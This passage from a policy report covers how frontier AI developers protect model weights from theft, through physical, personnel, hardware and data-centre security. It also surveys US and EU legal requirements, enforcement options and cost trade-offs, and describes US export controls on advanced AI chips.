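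Secure rooms protect the weights only if the people inside can be trusted, so the personnel stream gives every position one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level go through baseline checks and sign a standard non-disclosure agreement. Custodians of the weights, who are at the highest level, sit for interviews, provide references, accept intensive monitoring and agree to restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times.

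A company can also apply the rule of two to computers by splitting a decryption key into parts held by different people, so that no one person can unlock the weights. Two custodians could still conspire, but rotating the pairs makes this harder.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge limits on what a private company can do. Their vetting form imitates the one for US government security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against records it can lawfully obtain. They think developers may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring, and they have not settled how to vet foreign employees to an equivalent standard. Certification is also weak, since the company's own security chief would approve the rooms, and in their draft they ask whether that provides meaningful assurance.

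### Suppliers

A company that does all this could still install a chip that someone tampered with at the factory, and that chip could bypass every other defence. Under the supply chain stream, developers should keep a list of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical hardware by X-ray and electrical testing. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators (GPUs and other chips specialised for AI), they should test a sample to check, for example, that the chips keep other components out of their memory and reject unsigned firmware.

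These tests should catch counterfeits and careless manufacturing, but they seem less likely to catch a hidden circuit made by a state that knows how the chips will be tested. Buying from several suppliers is another standard precaution, because an attacker then has to compromise more than one. This is hard to do for AI chips because so few companies make them, and the draft calls for it only where feasible.

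Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, any device with access to the weights may run only trusted programs that have passed a thorough security review. RAND says the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review, because each depends on a lot of third-party code. A company would have to secure all of that code or write its own replacement.

### Protecting weights while chips use them

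Companies have long been able to encrypt data in storage and in transit, so a thief who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read the data without the key. Those methods don't protect data while chips are processing it, because the chips need it unencrypted, and anyone who controls the server can then try to read it from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while they are in use. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them only inside that area. RAND adds that the area must withstand physical attack, that the encryption key must be created there and never leave it, and that the area must run only signed, audited code that cannot output anything except the model's response.

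A developer can verify that a distant machine is set up this way through attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the fingerprint with its key. Another computer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software. It sends sensitive data only if both checks pass. If an attacker has altered the firmware, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

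RAND found overwhelming agreement on only two subjects, confidential computing and the importance of sound basic security. Support for confidential computing has continued since. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each backed it. It is especially useful to a developer that rents its servers, because it reduces how much the developer has to trust the cloud company's staff.

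The largest limitation is physical attack. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the threat models for commercial products exclude it, so the makers do not promise to protect data from someone who opens the server and probes the hardware. That is reasonable for most customers, but a frontier developer has to worry about a spy on the data centre's staff, who may have hours alone with the machine. The draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and, where appropriate, erase their secrets. Until such chips are available, protection against physical attack depends on the data centre's locks and guards.

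Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's CPU to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in the CPU could expose the weights.

Checking each piece of code separately also leaves room for what the draft calls a composition attack, in which someone who controls the server runs approved operations in an unapproved order that leaks data. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. A company could instead combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either method is practical for training.

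Training is generally less well protected. Gekker and colleagues report that current work on confidential computing focuses on running finished models, although training clusters hold equally sensitive material. Operators also worry that if nobody can see into the protected area, their own security teams will be unable to look inside when something goes wrong.

### A vault for weights

A more ambitious idea is to build hardware that never releases the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe this "secure weight module" as a tamper-resistant device to protect weights against theft or misuse, and rank it eighth in importance.

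Model weights could be kept in a device like the hardware security modules that banks use to guard cryptographic keys. A program sends the module a document to sign, and the module returns a signature. The key stays inside, and a good module destroys it if someone tries to break in. In 2024 RAND recommended developing similar devices with an interface designed for machine learning. The device would take a prompt and return an answer, but would have no command for reading the weights.

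The tamper-resistant hardware that protects cryptographic keys would probably be hard to scale up to model weights. A typical key is a few dozen bytes and fits in a small, slow chip. A frontier model can take up a terabyte or more and has to run at high speed across many accelerators, so the tamper-resistant casing might need to enclose a whole rack. The casing would also have to cope with heat, repairs and new models every few months. Customers could still distill the model from its answers.

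If engineers can build the module, it would be most valuable for serving customers, where air gaps are impossible and egress limits are weak. It would also reduce the number of people a company has to trust, because even an administrator with every password could not copy the weights it holds, although they could switch it off.

### Where ordinary data-centre standards fall short

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was written for AI training. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson also report a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centres.

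Conventional data centres concentrate their defences at the network's entrance, where they inspect incoming and outgoing traffic. But during AI training, most traffic runs between accelerators inside the building, which constantly exchange results. According to FAI, the networks that link the accelerators have no points where a security team could inspect this traffic. There may also be too much of it to monitor with the tools used elsewhere.

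Scale makes unusual events harder to interpret. Guo and Tomlinson observe that new AI data centres can dwarf the most powerful traditional supercomputers, and that the size and speed of these systems make real-time detection of anomalies very difficult. With hardware failing every day, a security team will see many false alarms. Disconnecting part of the cluster in response to an alarm can waste computing time across the whole run, which FAI lists among the factors that complicate the response to an attack. A manager with a deadline might therefore let the run continue despite an ambiguous warning.

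Frequent failures also lead developers to save regular checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model from which training can resume. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the unfinished model, and one saved near the end of a run is almost as valuable as the final weights. Keeping more checkpoints makes it easier to recover from failures but harder to keep the model secure. FAI found that existing standards do not cover checkpoints adequately, and wants companies to guard the places that store them as closely as their most privileged systems. Guo and Tomlinson describe a recovery technique that recalculates only the work lost in a failure, without going back to a checkpoint. If this technique became reliable enough, developers might be able to save fewer checkpoints.

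Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely, independently of the main operating system. The controllers in a cluster share a management network, and an attacker who gets into that network may be able to move from one server to thousands. FAI recommends tightly restricting access to it and treating it as one of the most sensitive networks in the building. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend that chips reject firmware the manufacturer has not signed, even when an attacker controls the server.

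Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears a shared accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may find someone else's data still there. RAND's SL3 benchmark avoids this risk by keeping weights off machines that other organisations use.

Neither document fully replaces the old standards. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to related work. FAI suggests starting from SP 800-53 and adding what AI needs. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft, which appeared a month later, the same way. This seems a sensible way to get a standard quickly, since many organisations already use SP 800-53. But it cannot supply missing technology, and a rule requiring companies to inspect traffic between accelerators will not achieve much until someone makes a device that can do it.

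### Training across several sites

Developers have begun to spread some of the largest training runs across several sites, because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. The cables are a new target for attackers, who may try to intercept the traffic or insert themselves between two sites and alter it.

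Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between the sites of the wider isolated network. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Their rules for the weights are much stricter. An enclave must fit in a single facility and must not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Anything too large for the egress limit must travel on encrypted disks.

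That rule conflicts with distributed training, in which sites must repeatedly combine their changes to the model. An uncompressed update contains one number for every weight, so at one byte per number, each site would have to send about 1 TB per update for the trillion-parameter model. Under the 1-megabit-per-second limit, that would take 93 days, as long as it would take a thief to copy the weights.

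Thiergart and colleagues speculate in the draft that some kinds of training might work with one data exchange a day, on disks carried by couriers, but they acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule. The alternative is to permit fast links between enclaves and rely on encryption, but they do not know whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the most capable states. Unless someone finds a way to do this, a developer whose next model needs more power than one site can supply may have to choose between training it and protecting it at SL5.

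## What security does the law require, and how much do developers have?

No US or EU law sets a RAND security level as a minimum for protecting model weights, so a developer forced to choose between SL5 and its next training run could lawfully choose the training run. US state laws mostly require large developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish. EU law requires "adequate" protection and lets the regulator judge what that means.

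### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

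The law requires companies to disclose their security commitments and keep them, but lets them choose their own level of security. A company that promised SL2 and delivered it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and delivered SL3 would break the law despite having better security. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. They may also redact details whose disclosure would harm their cybersecurity, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with less information for judging their security.

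No California agency routinely inspects developers' defences. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report it.

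New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these companies. The Act does not set a required level of security either.

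Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. How much the audits improve security will depend on what the auditors measure. If they only check whether a company follows its own framework, they can catch broken commitments but have no grounds to object to weak ones.

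### "Adequate" security in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a real standard. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, including the data centre, whereas California's clause mentions only weights. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

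A company can breach Article 55 by having poor security, even if it described that security honestly. The word "adequate" is vague, but the EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, makes it somewhat more specific. Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to setting a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The first two are roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. A company must also plan for hostile states if it ought to expect attacks from them, and it is hard to see how a frontier developer could reasonably rule them out.

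The Code also lists specific protections, such as encrypting stored weights and running background checks on staff with access to them, and lets a company substitute others that achieve the same goal. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days, even if no one was hurt.

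Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses of AI, but did not propose changing these dates. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents and evaluate models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million. That would concern a board far more than California's $1 million. However, the power to fine is only four months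 old, and companies have little evidence of how strictly the AI Office will interpret "adequate".

### What Congress might add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

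The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would be unlikely to raise security directly. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and a regulator might refuse it to a company that guarded its weights badly. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Because they would work there every day, they would have a good chance of noticing lax security, even if their main task was to test models. The draft would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, but it is less clear that this liability would cover what a thief did deliberately with a stolen copy.

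Power over releases is not well suited to preventing theft, because a model becomes worth stealing late in its training, possibly months before its developer applies to release it. A company that uses its best model only for its own research may never apply at all.

### Four ways to enforce a standard

If legislators wanted a security standard, they would have to decide who sets it and who checks compliance. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study separate from the one that defined the security levels. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Regimes weak in any of these had more security gaps. California's law is weak in at least two, because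 each company writes its own requirements and nobody regularly verifies that it follows them.

The study then outlines four models for AI. The last two columns give RAND's ratings, which are informed judgements about regimes that do not yet exist.

| Model | Who must comply | Who checks | Main penalty | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk general-purpose models | A new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections and its own test attacks | Fines, or suspension of operations | High | High |
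| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors, under an existing federal programme for cloud services | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, made public | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

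Under the first of the four approaches, Congress would pass a law requiring companies to register their models, submit security plans and pass inspections. This is the only approach for which Mitch and colleagues include protection against hostile states as a goal, and it is the most expensive for industry.

The second model would use the government's buying power, with three tiers of requirements based on how sensitive the government's use was. It would be quicker to start because it needs no new law from Congress, but its effect depends on how much a company wants federal customers. A developer that expected to earn far more by automating its own research could choose not to sell to the government. The government would also have to avoid making the requirements so strict that companies stopped applying.

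Under the third approach, companies would write the standard through a consortium. They could choose whether to join, but members would have to follow the standard. The engineers who write such rules know what works in a training cluster, but they also work for the companies that would have to pay for the security. The consortium also needs members, which gives it a reason to keep the requirements mild.

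Under the fourth model, the government would help willing companies without imposing a standard. It could share intelligence about attackers, have its experts try to break in, and open its personnel vetting programmes to AI developers. This help addresses real weaknesses, since a company cannot, for example, run a proper security clearance by itself. Congress could combine this model with one of the stricter ones, and a company required to defend itself against foreign spies would have a fair claim to some help.

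Mitch and colleagues do not favor one model. They think the choice should depend mainly on how much harm frontier AI could do and how far market incentives already protect against it. Someone who expects catastrophic risks has good reason to prefer the first model, while someone who expects ordinary commercial losses could reasonably settle for the third or fourth.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

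*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. In that report, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". If these assessments are right, the companies can probably stop most criminals but not a determined state.

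Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection has some merit, because SL3 depends on details that an outsider can't confirm from published documents and interviews, such as who can copy the weights and whether two people actually approve each change. But lack of access could hide weaknesses as easily as strengths, so it makes the rating less certain while giving little reason to think the true level is higher.

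The objection matters even less for the larger claim, that the companies could not keep out a top-tier state attack, because Anthropic agrees with that claim. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own report, says Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states attacking through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

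These protections are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic bases its levels on the safeguards it considers suitable for models of a given capability, whereas RAND's depend on the attackers to be stopped. Anthropic's levels also cover misuse by customers as well as theft. The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as preparation for models that were increasingly likely to need the standard.

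The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, hardware security keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several match measures in RAND's SL3 or SL4 benchmarks, so Anthropic seems to have parts of a serious programme. It attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version blacks out the caveats and doesn't show which six they apply to. Those details would help an attacker, but without them a reader cannot tell a strict limit on outgoing data from one with large exceptions.

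Anthropic also gives three reasons to expect the task to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. And as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards. A government that cracked down on distillation without raising security might therefore push some attackers towards theft.

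Less is public about OpenAI's defences, but outsiders have tested at least some of them. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, adds that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which companies reward outsiders for finding flaws. Running such a programme is good practice, and an intruder in one of a company's systems would still be far from reaching the weights, which should sit behind further defences. But three people are a small team by RAND's standards, and a criminal group could presumably hire as many and buy the same AI tools.

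*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the security of frontier companies in general at about SL3. This agreement slightly supports the rating, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because people who follow this subject read the same documents and talk to the same experts. The reviews that the *Financial Times* described covered only two companies, so the level at Google, Meta or xAI is uncertain.

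Companies' published frameworks are easier to compare, and they matter more now that California makes them binding. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The criteria cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not mean that a company's weights are easy to steal. But the results suggest that a law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks will, for now, require little of them.

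### What the companies plan to do

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. One is to achieve "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic added physical security at its data centres to the list in October 2026 because it is building more of its own.

Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as early as the start of 2027. A model would be most valuable to a rival state at that point, and the hardening work could finish some months too late. The SL5 Task Force's own target is later still, in 2028 or 2029.

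Both companies are also looking for people who understand espionage. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. Such recruits should help with bribery and infiltration, the threats that ordinary security engineers know least about, but they can't make up for an insecure chip or a network connected to the internet.

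### What better security costs

The cost of security is large but uncertain. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. SL3 and SL4 should cost much less, since a company can reach SL3 mostly by managing its existing equipment better. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks.

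Lost research time may worry the companies more. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Rosen said better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development. RAND's SL4, for example, includes a 24-hour wait for changes to code that handles the weights. A team that tries an idea, studies the result and then picks the next idea might get through five rounds in a day without the wait, but only one with it. The rule covers only part of a company's code, and a team can work on other things while it waits. The overall slowdown would therefore be much smaller than fivefold, though nobody outside the companies can say how much smaller.

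By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments with extreme security practices and was running its own workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had not added matching physical protections because it put other work first. In May, it had said that early discussions left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one or two years. It has since said that it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Running a finished model in isolation is easier than isolating research because it involves fewer people and fewer code changes.

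A published result from these tests would be very useful to legislators. Today one side can claim that isolation would severely hamper research and the other that it would barely affect companies, and neither has numbers. An estimate from Anthropic would need scrutiny, since the company would be subject to any rule based on it, but it would be better than having no estimate.

Security measures also make hiring harder. Researchers may dislike background checks, monitored computers and limits on where they can work afterwards, and the best can choose among several employers. If only one company imposed these conditions, it would risk losing staff to competitors. Rules that favoured American citizens would make hiring harder still, because many researchers come from abroad.

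### Why a company in a race spends too little

A theft of weights would hurt the developer, so every developer has some reason to prevent it. But most of the harm could fall on other people, and a major drawback of prevention is falling behind competitors.

Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost a company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. A security programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points, but it would require $500 million for equipment and staff, and it would slow research enough to lose the company $2.5 billion in business to rivals. The programme would therefore cost the company $3 billion and reduce its expected losses by $1 billion (a tenth of $10 billion). The company would turn it down, even though it would reduce everyone else's expected losses by $9 billion.

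If a law required the same programme of every rival, they would all slow down. The $2.5 billion loss would mostly disappear, and the company would spend $500 million to gain $1 billion, so it might support the law. But it would gain even more if only its rivals complied, because it could take business from them. The law would therefore need inspections and real penalties. Imposing the same burden on rivals would not be enough if equipment and staff alone cost $2 billion. The company would still refuse to adopt the programme voluntarily, although the public would gain from it.

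Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits this account. It now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", apparently referring to its recommendations for the industry. The goals in its roadmap are "not hard commitments", although the company promises to grade its progress in public.

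A sceptic could answer that this position is convenient for a rich company. The argument explains why a firm might hold back from measures that would set research back by months, such as isolating its networks. It is a much weaker excuse for delaying measures that would barely slow research, such as signing every program that runs near the weights. Neuberger concludes that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

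The most serious difficulty with the competition argument is that an American law would not slow developers in China, so it could change who wins the race. Theft could also change who wins. Suppose American developers lead by eight months, strict security would delay them by two months, and a successful theft would erase their lead. If strict security ruled out theft, they would keep a six-month lead. Without it, their expected lead would be less than six months if the chance of theft exceeded one in four. If strict security only reduced the risk, the chance of theft without it would have to be higher still to justify the delay. People who think Chinese intelligence is likely to succeed should therefore support stricter security even if they care only about winning the race.

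### Could a mandate come too early?

The main objection to a binding standard is that it might lock in bad advice, as some password rules did. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months. NIST advised against this in 2017 because people tended to choose weak passwords and alter them slightly each time. Some industry rules kept the requirement for years afterwards, so companies continued an unhelpful practice to pass audits.

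AI security is younger than password security and changes faster. Even the SL5 draft does not yet specify a number for its cap on outgoing data. A law that set one now would probably set the wrong one, and engineers would spend their time proving compliance instead of looking for better defences. Small companies would suffer most, because they have fewer people to do the paperwork. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that overly stringent rules could limit innovation, keep small firms out and harm American competitiveness.

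Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring a result, such as keeping out a well-funded criminal group, and letting companies choose the method. But it is harder for an inspector to check whether a company would survive an attack that has not happened than whether its staff use hardware keys. Test attacks help, though they are better at showing whether a company could keep out criminals than foreign intelligence services, whose best methods the testers may not know. This is probably why the government-enforced model that Mitch and colleagues describe combines fixed requirements with required outcomes, and has government teams both audit and attack the systems.

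The objection is also weaker for the lower security levels. Few people would argue that encrypting weights or storing them only on servers, as SL2 requires, will become outdated. Requiring those measures now carries little risk of writing a mistake into law, and most of SL3 looks fairly safe to require too. Above SL3 the choice is harder, because the measures for defending against states are the least settled and take the longest to build. A government that waits for agreement before ordering secure buildings and redesigned chips may get them years after it needs them. Nevo's proposal to develop the tools first and decide on a mandate later would avoid some of that delay, provided that someone pays for the development before the law is settled.

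## Who may buy or rent advanced AI chips?

Security rules for developers protect only the models of companies that a government can regulate. To slow the training of rival models elsewhere, the United States also limits who can get advanced AI chips. It mainly uses export controls, which require a seller to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides whether to grant licences. Since 2022 it has tightened the rules for AI chips several times and loosened them more than once.

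### The first controls

The first controls date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and also covered the machines that make such chips. BIS expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use advanced AI for planning, weapons design and surveillance.

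At first a chip needed a licence only if it was fast and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so these versions needed licences too. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they operate. Before that, a Chinese company could buy the chips through a subsidiary in another country.

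BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A seller therefore can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different number format.

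The strictest controls start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. They also cover chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. Sellers still design chips to stay under the limits. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has a TPP of about 2,370, just below a lower threshold of 2,400.

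### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It has come closer than any other American measure to the proposal to secure chips, clusters and weights together.

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy them without one if they accepted certain conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country, including Poland and Switzerland, had a quota.

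A single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H200s, without a licence. A country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s. A data-centre company that BIS had approved could have 320,000 H200s in one country by 2027. BIS set the larger allowances for approved companies to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

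Approval depended partly on security. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, approved companies had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, so a data-centre company in Brazil, for example, would have had a commercial reason to protect its building and network. American companies that wanted a single approval for data centres worldwide also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

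### The control on weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally have refused unless the recipient came from an allied country. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they trained the model on chips made with American technology.

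The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule strict because even one leak could give a terrorist group the model permanently. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already available around the world. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. The EU's Code of Practice has similar exemptions.

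The rule also covered distillation, a possible way around the threshold. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from one closed model, the developer had to count the operations used to train that model too.

Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on access through apps and similar services. A developer could therefore sell access to its model almost everywhere while keeping the model's weights in a few secure places.

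An export licence requirement does little by itself to prevent theft, because a thief would not apply for a licence. The protection came from storage conditions. For example, the exception for allies required the weights to stay in a facility that met the baseline security obligations.

The rule was never really tested, because exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the category it had created for weights. The United States now has no export category written for frontier weights.

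### Why an H200 qualifies for China and a B200 does not

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused applications to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to a case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

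Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. It matters a great deal when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth. The H20 has a low TPP, but its memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

The manufacturers' published specifications give these results:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP (must be under 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (must be under 6,500) | Case-by-case review? |
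|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, fails both tests. The MI325X passes the first by less than 1%, which suggests that BIS picked the chips it wanted to allow and set the limits to fit them. The rules use Nvidia's ordinary speed figures, not the doubled ones it advertises for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero. The doubled figures would give the H200 a TPP of about 31,700, which is over the limit.

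Limiting each chip's performance makes computing more expensive for Chinese buyers but doesn't cap the total they can buy. A company needs about 2.3 H200s to match the raw speed of one B200, plus more electricity and networking. The policy also has a generous cap on quantity, which lets a seller send China up to half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China, ten times the Diffusion Rule's quota for a country like Poland.

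The seller must also show that exports to China won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer cannot be a military user and must describe its physical security. A buyer that rents out the chips must screen its customers. Unless BIS agrees, it also may not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. This last condition keeps a small part of the control on weights, but BIS would probably struggle to enforce it inside China, where its inspectors depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

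Baker McKenzie, a law firm, connects the policy to a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed on the same day. The policy applies only to exports from the US, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the US, where the importer pays the tariff. The US government therefore earns money from sales it also reviews for security.

The policy is stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on those in China. If a Chinese company applies for H200s for a data centre in Beijing, BIS will review the application case by case, but it will normally refuse the same company's application for a data centre in Malaysia.

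Since 2023, Chinese companies' foreign branches have needed a licence for advanced chips. Some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new section of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

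### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own. It can send its code and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train the model there, and download the finished weights. The chips stay in Malaysia, and their owner may be a Malaysian company that bought them legally.

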